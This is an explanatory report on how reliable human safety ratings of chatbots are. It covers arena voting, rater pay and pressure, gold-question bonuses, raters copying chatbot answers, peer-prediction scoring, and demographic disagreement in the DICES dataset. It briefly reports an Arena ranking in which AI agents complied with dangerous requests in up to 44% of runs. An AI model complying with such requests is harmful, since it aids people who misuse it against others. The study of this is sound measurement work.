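It takes many votes to judge whether one user is attentive. Suppose every user is either fully attentive, picking the better model 70% of the time (m = 70%), or fully careless, picking at random. A record of 35 correct picks in 50 comparisons is about 60 times as likely to come from an attentive user as from a careless one. A record of 7 in 10 is only about 2.3 times as likely.

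The votes alone also can't establish m. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive public that prefers one model 60% of the time would produce the same vote split as a public with an attentiveness of 0.2 that would always prefer that model if it paid attention. To tell the two apart, they suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons, so the method would still rely on a small set of expert answers.

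Cai and Li's main analysis also assumes that m is the same for every user, although they discuss grouping users when it differs. That assumption is risky for safety judgements. If the stronger model is also more willing to discuss dangerous subjects, a cautious user may read every answer closely and still prefer the weaker model. The method would class that user as careless, and the developer would train on the votes of less cautious users.

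### What a popularity vote shows about safety

Visitors are good at telling when a model has misunderstood them, talked down to them or refused a harmless request. Experts who write policies may not notice these faults in a safety-trained model. If someone asks about a painkiller and one model refuses while the other answers and adds a helpline, they will probably vote for the answer.

The same person asked because they didn't know the daily limit, so they can't tell whether that answer gets it right. Cai and Li describe users as the best experts on answers to their own questions. This is more plausible when the issue is what a user wanted than when it is a medical fact.

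When a request is harmful, voters may favor the less safe model. A visitor who asks for help with a scam will tend to prefer the model that helps, and the scam's victims have no vote. Such requests are also too rare to affect a model's score much. Arena recently picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations, or about 0.4%. The true share may be higher, but at 0.4%, a model that always complied would score less than 2 points above an otherwise equal model that always refused, even if everyone who made such a request voted for the model that complied.

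Arena used AI models as graders instead of visitors' votes for its first safety ranking of AI agents, published on 3 December 2026. They graded what 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, did when given each of 735 requests five times. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for the safest to 44.2% for the least safe. In 29.5% of cases, a model began to act but eventually refused.

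## Paid raters: bonuses, working conditions and answers written by AI

Developers have more influence over how carefully paid raters work than over how carefully Chatbot Arena's visitors vote, because careless raters can lose a bonus or their job and careless visitors lose nothing. But some paid raters work under conditions that make careful judgement difficult, and any paid rater can now ask a chatbot for the answer.

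Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October 2026. Mercor, a start-up that hires people to produce and grade training data, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day for each contractor.

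AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median worker had 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% earned anything for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn $11.76 for each hour of working and waiting. The union found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to reply.

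The work can also stop without notice. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, a Meta project that had employed some 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. It then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Both articles rely on Business Insider. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

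凤凰网 reports on Katya, a writer whose first Mercor project paused after she had worked on it for two days and never restarted. When Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, starting in 45 minutes, she accepted and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Employers can also shut down. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, which used to label data for both companies, is liquidating.

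### How working conditions could affect ratings

In the union's survey, 69% of workers had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Some told interviewers that they earned nothing for time beyond the limit.

Ten people who rated Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic, described similar pressure to The Guardian (article reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Reading two such answers takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so the time left for fact-checking and rating fell by more than half, from 26 minutes to 11.

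Raters without time to check facts have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds, so they are likely to make the same errors. Lack of expertise has a similar effect. In December 2024 Google told raters to stop skipping questions outside their knowledge, including medical ones, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

The survey and the interviews rely on what people reported. Neither compared ratings with correct answers, so they can't show how much accuracy drops. The Planet Hunters experiment measured accuracy on a different task, and the workers who hurried most missed slightly more transits.

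Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, mistakes by these raters would distort Google's tests of its models more than the models' training.

The raters also complained that when two of them disagreed, they had to meet and settle on one answer. One said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist, told The Guardian that such discussion can improve accuracy but that confident or highly motivated people may sway the result. If one rater always gives way, the two answers contain no more information than one, even though inter-rater agreement looks perfect. An employer could keep the discussion but record each rater's original answer as well as the agreed one.

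Raters also said that their instructions changed too quickly to apply consistently. In April 2025 GlobalLogic sent out new guidelines that allowed a chatbot to repeat a user's hate speech but not to produce its own. Google says its policy on hate speech has not changed. A dataset that mixes ratings from before and after guidelines like these will contain contradictory labels for similar answers, even if every rater followed instructions carefully.

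Many workers do not know how their employer judges them. In the union's survey, only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 31% had had their account suspended at some point. The journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted by Longreads, writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Employers have a reason to hide which items are gold questions, since raters who knew could take care over those and rush the rest. But hiding the standards weakens the incentive to work carefully, because raters can't tell whether more care will make any difference.

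### A bonus for effort nobody can see

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model in which an employer sets the terms of pay and a rater, who knows the rules, chooses how much effort to make in response. The employer can see the rater's answers but not the effort.

In one version, effort is the share of items that the rater really considers, and the rater answers the others at random. Cai and Li modelled chatbot users' attentiveness in the same way, but here the rater chooses the share after weighing the pay against the effort. Each side wants to maximise its own gain:

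rater's gain = value of the pay − cost of the effort

employer's gain = value of the answers − pay.

The employer pays a fixed amount, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on n gold questions. Liu and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and that raters dislike risk. Such a rater values a 90% chance of a $50 bonus at less than $45, so the employer must offer more to get the same effort. The employer's loss is the difference between what it gains under this scheme and what it would gain if it could see the effort and pay for it directly.

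With the best pass/fail bonus, this loss shrinks at a rate of about

1 / √(n log n).

Increasing the number of gold questions from 100 to 1,000 therefore reduces the loss only to about a quarter of its original size. This is surprisingly slow, because if a rater's effort were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as the employer added questions.

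Raters can respond to a more precise test by making less effort. Suppose that a fully attentive rater gets every gold question right, the pass mark for the bonus is 80%, and there are 100 questions. A rater who considers 80% of the items will get about 90% right and is almost certain to pass. One who considers only 70% will get about 85% right and still has a 93% chance of passing. With 1,000 questions, luck matters less, so a rater can consider only 64% of the items, score about 82% and still pass 95% of the time.

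The employer can raise the pass mark to restore the effort it wants, but the rater will again work close to the mark, where chance decides some results. Asking more questions narrows the range in which chance matters, but the rater still has a reason to stay near the mark.

Liu and colleagues also consider paying a little for each gold question answered correctly. The loss then shrinks as 1/n, so ten times as many gold questions cut it to a tenth. Pay varies less, because one unlucky answer costs the rater a small amount rather than the whole bonus. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in a pass mark, which lets the employer aim for a specific level of effort. Suspension resembles a harsh pass/fail scheme, because a rater just below the standard loses everything.

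If the model is right, gold questions should look like the other items and have answers that nearly everyone agrees on. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. If raters earn $15 an hour and spend five minutes on each question, a hundred gold questions would cost $125 per rater, which makes sense only for people who will rate a great many items.

### What two gold questions revealed

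Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 people hired through Prolific. Each person read nine requests to a chatbot and picked the safer of two answers to each. One request asked how to smuggle weapons past customs. Two of the nine were gold questions. Everyone received a small base payment, and those who got both gold questions right earned a bonus of half that amount.

Half of the group had two realistic gold questions, which looked like all the others. The researchers had chosen the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. The other 45 people saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select to get the bonus. Survey researchers often use such instructed checks. The researchers then compared how the two halves did on the other seven items, which also had fairly clear answers.

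| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated careful from careless raters better, probably because they tested the same skill as the rest of the work. An instructed check, which includes a sentence telling raters which answer to choose, only tests whether they noticed that sentence. In one such check, raters were told to choose the answer that explained how to make a former partner feel bad. A rater who compared the two answers carefully but missed the instruction would have picked the safer one and failed. The instruction also gave the check away, so a careless rater could look for it and ignore everything else.

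The evidence for this advantage is weak. The two gaps differ by four points, but with 45 people in each group and only seven scored items per person, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about five points.

The experiment shows that gold questions can identify raters who are already careful. It doesn't show that bonuses make people more careful, because everyone could earn one and there was no comparison group. The evidence that bonuses change behaviour comes from the earlier experiments on pay for performance, which found an improvement where extra effort could lead to better answers.

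A two-question test is also so short that someone answering at random would pass it a quarter of the time. Even an attentive rater may give a different verdict when asked the same question again.

The raters who failed were still right about 80% of the time. On items as clear as these, a majority vote of five such raters would be right about 95% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

### When a chatbot does the rating

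A rater with five minutes to judge an essay-length answer can save a lot of time by pasting it into a chatbot. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were summarising texts. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, report the finding as up to 40% of workers using language models. This figure is a poor guide to ratings in 2026, because chatbots are now much better and more widely used, but raters also have less to gain by cheating when they only have to click on one of two answers instead of writing a summary. Cheating is also harder to detect in ratings, because a click has no writing style for a detection program to examine.

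Raters who use the same chatbot get much the same answers, so they share its errors. If three out of five raters copy one model, the majority vote is that model's answer.

Rules that weight raters can make this worse. Suppose ten raters judge the same items, each with two possible answers. Six work honestly and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The other four copy a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. Two honest raters agree on

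0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the items, and an honest rater agrees with the chatbot on 65%. The four copiers always agree with one another. On average, an honest rater agrees with the other nine 67% of the time, while a copier agrees with them 77% of the time. A rule that rewards agreement will therefore give the most weight to the least accurate raters. Dawid-Skene has the same weakness.

Gold questions may not catch raters who copy from chatbots either. Liu and colleagues chose questions for which a reward model gave one answer a very high probability, and a good chatbot would probably get these right. It could also pass an attention check that tells raters to select the second answer. To catch copiers, a developer would need questions that careful people answer correctly and popular chatbots get wrong. These are harder to find, and they stop working when the chatbots improve.

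How much it matters that raters copy answers from a chatbot depends on their role. If they only have to apply the developer's written policy, a chatbot may do that as well as a hurried person, though the developer could have used the chatbot directly for far less money. If the developer wants to know what people find harmful, copied answers are worthless even if they are sensible. A reward model trained on them would learn the chatbot's judgements, including any that the developer had hoped human raters would correct.

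### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. It pays raters according to how much their answers help predict other raters' answers. Simply paying for agreement does not work, because raters can agree by always giving the most common answer.

Suppose that Maya and Tom label chatbot answers, 5% of which are harmful, and are paid a bonus each time their labels agree. Each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers. But Maya labels about 86% of all answers "safe", so if Tom stopped reading and always chose "safe", he would agree with her 86% of the time and earn more.

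A version called correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting a penalty. It rewards two raters for agreeing about the same item, and penalises them when one rater's answer about one item matches the other's answer about a different item. With two options, the score is

how often they agree on the same item − how often their answers to different items match.

If both work carefully, the second figure is 0.14² + 0.86² = 76%, since each of them says "harmful" 14% of the time. Their score is 82 − 76 = 6 points. If Tom always says "safe", both figures are 86% and the score is zero. Random answers also score zero, so Tom can only earn something if his answers depend on the items he is rating.

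Copying the same chatbot also meets this condition. If the chatbot labels items "harmful" as often as Maya does, two raters who copy it agree on every item and score 100 − 76 = 24 points, four times as much as two careful raters.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having the developer ask a chatbot too, sort the items by its answer and calculate scores separately within each group. Among the items the chatbot labels safe, the copiers always answer "safe", so they agree just as often on different items as on the same one and score zero. Maya and Tom still earn something because both can spot a harmful answer that the chatbot missed.

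| How Maya and Tom rate | Same item | Different items | Ordinary score | Score after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both carefully | 82% | 76% | 6 | 4.5 |
| Maya carefully, Tom always "safe" | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy one chatbot | 100% | 76% | 24 | 0 |

The figures in the last column hold if the chatbot is also right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of Maya's and Tom's. Careful raters lose some of their score because the method gives no credit for information already in the chatbot's answer.

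### Testing the method on toxicity and preferences

The researchers tried this on two real collections of ratings. One contains 3,459 comments on political news from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, each labelled by five Mechanical Turk workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contains 10,461 preference comparisons between chatbot answers, each with four raters from Prolific, two of them experts.

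Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. There were three kinds of cheat, making up to 20% of the raters each: those who copied a language model, those who answered at random, and those who nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method scored a real rater above a simulated cheat. A perfect method would get a result of 1, and guessing would get 0.5. The figures in brackets show how low the result fell in the worst tenth of the mixtures they tried, with GPT-4 as the model that cheats copied.

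| Judgement | Simple agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Dawid-Skene | Adapted peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preference | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

On toxicity, the adapted method was only slightly better than ordinary peer prediction. On preferences it was much better, and the older methods sometimes did worse than guessing, ranking the cheats above the real raters. One likely reason is that GPT-4's preferences predicted a human rater's answers better than one expert's preferences predicted another's. A method that rewards agreement would therefore have scored a rater who copied GPT-4 above an expert.

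In most cases, having the chatbot's answers to half the items was enough for the developer to beat ordinary peer prediction.

The method works best if the developer uses the same chatbot as the cheats, because otherwise the copied answers still agree more than the sorting can explain. When the developer doesn't know which model people are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several models and keeping the lowest score. Dawid-Skene often does better than this method when the cheats answer at random or always choose the most common label. It also works well when there are few copiers or they all use different models, since their answers then differ from most other raters' answers.

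Even two answers from the same chatbot remained somewhat correlated after the sorting. As a result, the method can detect people who copy some or all of their answers, but it is not guaranteed to detect someone who works out their own answer and then blends it with the chatbot's to raise their score. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because it takes more effort than honest work. Raters might still learn to do it if their income depended on the score, but the experiment could not test this because it paid nobody.

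The scoring also relies on raters being broadly alike. A rater from a minority who consistently finds different things offensive will agree less often with a randomly chosen colleague, and so get a lower score, however carefully they work. Dawid-Skene has the same flaw, but with this scoring it could cost the rater money.

Even without such differences, a developer who suspended people for low scores would punish many honest raters. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raters are cheating, and the method performs as it did on preferences, at 0.85. If the scores of honest raters and cheats follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 67 of the cheats would also catch about 135 honest raters. It would be safer to use the scores to choose whose work to check more closely, or whose answers to give less weight, than to use them to withhold pay.

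## DICES: chatbot safety rated by over a hundred people per conversation

A rater who often disagrees with colleagues may be careless or may hold different views, and the usual three to five ratings per item are too few to tell which. For *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. For a larger set of 990 conversations, they collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

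### Who rated, and what they were asked

The conversations are at most five turns long and come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into saying something unsafe. Raters read the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply. For the set of 350, they answered 16 safety questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, each with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and 6% "unsure".

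This way of combining one person's answers magnifies small slips. If a rater wrongly clicks "yes" on 2% of questions, independently each time, the chance of calling a perfectly safe reply unsafe is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28%.

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, so that each group would be large enough to compare with the others. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, so a gap between groups can't come from one group having seen worse replies. The raters were contractors. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the raters received a standard wage that met living-wage laws in their country, but does not give the amount.

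Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. With a hundred raters per conversation, chance can explain very little of this. If the raters were meant to apply Google's policy, they shared a large error, but if they were meant to report what the public finds harmful, the experts' labels were the ones that didn't match the public's view. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which analyses the same disagreements, advises against treating the expert labels as the truth.

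### Removing careless raters

After the rating was finished, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters. Some had worked suspiciously fast, compared with a median of two minutes per conversation, and some had given every conversation the same label.

The removals changed the panel's balance of gender and race. Of the 61 men, 14 were removed, compared with only 5 of the 62 women. Six of the 29 Black raters were removed, as were five of the 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latino raters.

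Aroyo and colleagues do not compare the ratings with and without the 19 removed raters. Including them would have moved the share of "unsafe" ratings from 33% to somewhere between 28%, if they had called everything safe, and 43%, if they had called everything unsafe. Disagreement was still high among the 104 who remained, so most of it did not come from people who were obviously not reading.

Homan and colleagues add that one warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each suspect's answers by hand before excluding anyone, which gave careful dissenters some protection. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that agreement scores encourage developers to skip that check. Dropping raters who disagree always raises the score, even if the remaining labels are no better.

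### Age, gender, ethnicity and country

Homan and colleagues combined both sets, with 101,286 ratings from 252 people, and fitted a model of this form:

rating = baseline + rater's own leaning + conversation's own level + effects of ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase of data collection.

The model accounts for each rater's own leaning because otherwise one very strict person's 350 ratings would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. A second version lets the effects combine, so the effect of being a woman, for example, can vary with the rater's ethnicity.

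| Comparison | Estimate | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity alone | No clear difference between the main groups | – |
| Gender alone | A difference probably exists | 89% likely to exist, 38% likely to be large |
| Each step up in generation | 35% fewer "safe" ratings | 94% likely to be large |
| East Asian women and White men | The women were 53.5% less likely to say "unsafe" | – |
| Indigenous raters, benign and extreme conversations | Chance of "unsafe" rises from 20% to 53%, compared with an 11-point rise for White raters | 96% likely to matter, 23% likely to be large |

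The direction of the age difference is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text on the estimate, older generations gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption and the discussion, younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. The Indigenous group had only ten people, from peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans.

The model also has no separate term for country, so differences between Indian and American raters can appear only indirectly, mostly through ethnicity. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the model can't show whether living in India contributed.

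Letting the demographic effects combine raised the share of variation explained by the model's measured factors from 28% to 30%. Those factors include the phase, which partly reflects which conversations people saw. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested for group differences by shuffling the raters' group labels and checking whether the real groups stood out from the shuffled ones. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, cite their finding that White men were more likely to rate conversations as safe. Group differences in DICES are therefore real, but a rater's group is a weak predictor of how that person will vote.

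### Four verdicts on one reply

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States explains the gap.

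The table compares the real panel with an invented one of 80 White and 20 Black raters, who vote at the same rates as their counterparts in DICES.

| Rule | Real panel of 104 | Invented panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe (59%) | Not unsafe (43%) |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Unsafe if most of any ethnic group says so | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Separate label for each group | Black raters: unsafe. White raters: not unsafe | The same |

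The majority verdict reverses between the two panels even though nobody's opinion has changed. The mean shows that opinion was divided, but a developer who has to block or allow the reply still needs a cut-off. A 50% cut-off gives the same answers as the majority vote, and a 40% cut-off would block the reply on both panels. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each such rule reflects a different view of whose objections should count, and that developers shouldn't choose one only because it predicts well.

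Letting any group object protects minorities but is very sensitive to chance. Suppose 40% of people in every ethnic group find a reply unsafe, so the groups don't differ. With DICES's five groups of 13 to 25 raters, there is still about a 60% chance that a majority of at least one group will say "unsafe". Chance could also explain the gap in the lynching example, which Homan and colleagues picked as an illustration. With about two dozen raters on each side, gaps as wide as 34 points would turn up by chance in a few of 350 conversations, although here there is an obvious reason for a real difference.

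Separate labels avoid overruling anyone, but the developer has to decide which groups to separate, as with NUTMEG. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024) compared ways of combining safety labels from demographically varied raters. It found that the labels contradicted one another, and that existing methods failed to remove the contradictions and also erased differences between people who belong to overlapping groups. Homan and colleagues' results show how such differences can be lost. East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe than White raters did and South Asian women called more, so a single label for "Asian women" could look much like the label for everyone else.

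Yang and colleagues suggest using measures from welfare economics to show how badly each rule treats the group it serves worst. A developer could then see how much a rule disadvantages a minority, but would still have to decide how much disadvantage is acceptable.

### How many raters are enough?

Movva and colleagues analysed verdicts from 112 of the DICES raters. The median rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of the whole crowd, and the average of three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.72 with it. When the researchers split the crowd into two random halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

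All three figures fit a standard formula from psychological testing. If r is the typical correlation between two individual raters, then

correlation of n raters' average with a very large crowd's = √(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)).

An r of 0.26 reproduces the published figures almost exactly, and the formula then fills in the rest:

| Raters per conversation | Correlation with the crowd's average |
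|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Five raters are enough to sort conversations roughly from least to most worrying, and a developer who only wants the overall average gains little from using more than about 20. Getting an equally good average for each of five groups takes about 20 raters per group, or 100 in total, which is roughly the size of the DICES panel.

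In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) asked how many ratings it takes to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one. They drew random samples of conversations and raters from DICES to represent human opinion, then simulated two models. Model A's answers were another sample from the same raters. Model B's were the same kind of sample, but with a fraction of the answers replaced at random, so a sound test should rate A higher. The researchers tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 100 raters per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

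They did the same with a collection of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The table gives the smallest budget needed to reliably detect the difference when 30% of B's answers were random, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
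| DICES | Majority labels | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Share of raters choosing each answer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Majority labels | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Share of raters choosing each answer | 1,000 | 20 |

On DICES, comparing majority labels required five times as many ratings as comparing shares. When only 20% of B's answers were random, comparing majority labels failed even with 50,000 ratings, while comparing shares needed 2,500. The aggregation rule made a large difference here because a majority label discards the split in opinion that the raters were paid to reveal.

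The best numbers of raters per conversation on DICES are far above the usual three to five. But these numbers are best for dividing a small budget, so they don't prove that five raters would be too few with a larger one. For majority labels on toxic comments, a single rater on each of many comments worked best, but that may be because each comment had only about five raters to sample from. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters per conversation, its results began to look similar.

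The simulations also show that results look more certain than they are when researchers ignore that the same people rate many items. A strict rater is strict on every item in their batch, so errors cancel more slowly than they would with a new person for each item. With 5,000 ratings on DICES, the probability of getting such a clear result by luck appeared to be 1.9% but was really 4.5%. For majority labels on the toxic comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

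More raters also make a split vote easier to interpret. With only three labels per post, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) could not tell whether a lone dissenter had a different threshold for hate speech or had misread the post. If 40 out of 100 people dissent, one or two misreadings no longer matter.

### GPT-4 as one more rater

In 2024 Movva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the crowd's average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd's average more closely than about four fifths of the individual raters did, but less closely than the average of three people's ratings did.

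The figure is dated because GPT-4 is long out of date. Even then, newer models did not always match the crowd more closely, as the later GPT-4o scored only 0.51 with the same instructions. *SimBench* (2025) has since used the 990 conversations for a harder test, in which models must predict how a whole group's answers divide.

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations "safe" that most people rated "unsafe". In 17 of those, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, and the raters seem to have objected to a chatbot giving such advice at all. GPT-4 was stricter than the crowd in 21 other conversations, usually about a stereotype or a failure to condemn a hateful remark. Replacing these raters with GPT-4 would have made the labels cheaper, but it would also have changed the developer's policy on advice and hate speech.

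GPT-4 also could not predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would find less safe than White raters did. Knowing a person's group would not have helped much in predicting that individual's ratings, because people of the same ethnicity and gender often varied as much in how closely they agreed with GPT-4 as the raters did overall.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions or different values

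Raters' own explanations can help explain why they disagree. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to each judge the harm in about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images and invited them to comment. A third of the raters wrote nothing, while 90 people wrote more than 20 comments each, which made up over a third of the 5,372 comments. The comments therefore mostly show how the more talkative raters were thinking.

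One image came from the request "Red paint over man sleeping". Most of its raters marked it as violent and four marked it as not harmful. One commenter pointed out that the red was described as paint, and another that people would take it for blood without the explanation. Both had plainly looked at the image and read the request. They disagreed about whether a picture is harmful in itself or only in light of the request, which a line in the instructions could have settled.

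Raters also gave higher scores when asked how harmful others would find an image than when asked how harmful they found it themselves. Some counted distorted faces or a poor match with the request as harm, though the form had no category for these.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* that some people use only the ends of a scale from 0 to 4, while others stay near the middle. They propose checking whether a group's higher scores go with a higher chance that experts, following written rules, found a violation. Without such a check, a difference in how two groups use the scale can look like a difference in what they find harmful.

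Asking for reasons is slow, and people often can't say accurately why they made a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead work out each rater's unstated policy from the labels alone:

1. List features that may bear on safety, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject".
2. Have a language model record which features each conversation contains.
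3. For each rater, find a short set of rules that reproduces the labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is".
4. Compare the rater's rules with rules fitted in the same way to the expert labels.

To test the method, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. They then applied the method to the human raters in DICES.

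Some of those raters had marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the last reply, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

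The method also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot answers warmly and moves on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, which raters with a college degree called unsafe and those without one called safe. Majority labels would hide many such objections, because most groups had their own rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had rated safe.

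Each of these causes needs a different response, but Dawid-Skene would treat them all as error. Speeding and identical answers require checks on raters' work, and a misread task requires clearer instructions. An unclear policy needs a decision from the developer. If raters' values differ, someone has to choose whose values to follow.

These categories can be hard to tell apart. A rater who marks a conversation as unsafe because the user was hateful may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and think a chatbot shouldn't keep talking to such a user. The labels would be the same in either case, and so would the rules inferred from them. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between unclear policy and values, since clarifying a policy often means choosing a side. To find out whether the rater misread the instructions, a developer could clarify them and see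 whether the rater's verdicts change.

The inferred rules help to rule out random clicking as an explanation. A rater who clicked at random wouldn't consistently object to follow-up questions. If a simple rule predicts a rater's verdicts on conversations that weren't used to fit it, the rater was almost certainly reading them.

### Three psychiatrists

Experts might agree where crowds do not. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies by four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of practice and discussion, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

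The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. A value below 0.40 counts as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, to 0.295, for how well it listened, and was 0.269 for all the scores together. The psychiatrists differed most on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thinking, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder.

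In interviews afterwards, each described a consistent approach. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might drive them away. Expert C stressed that a chatbot knows nothing about the user's culture or circumstances, and gave a high score for stating limits only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pretend to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8 for the same quality.

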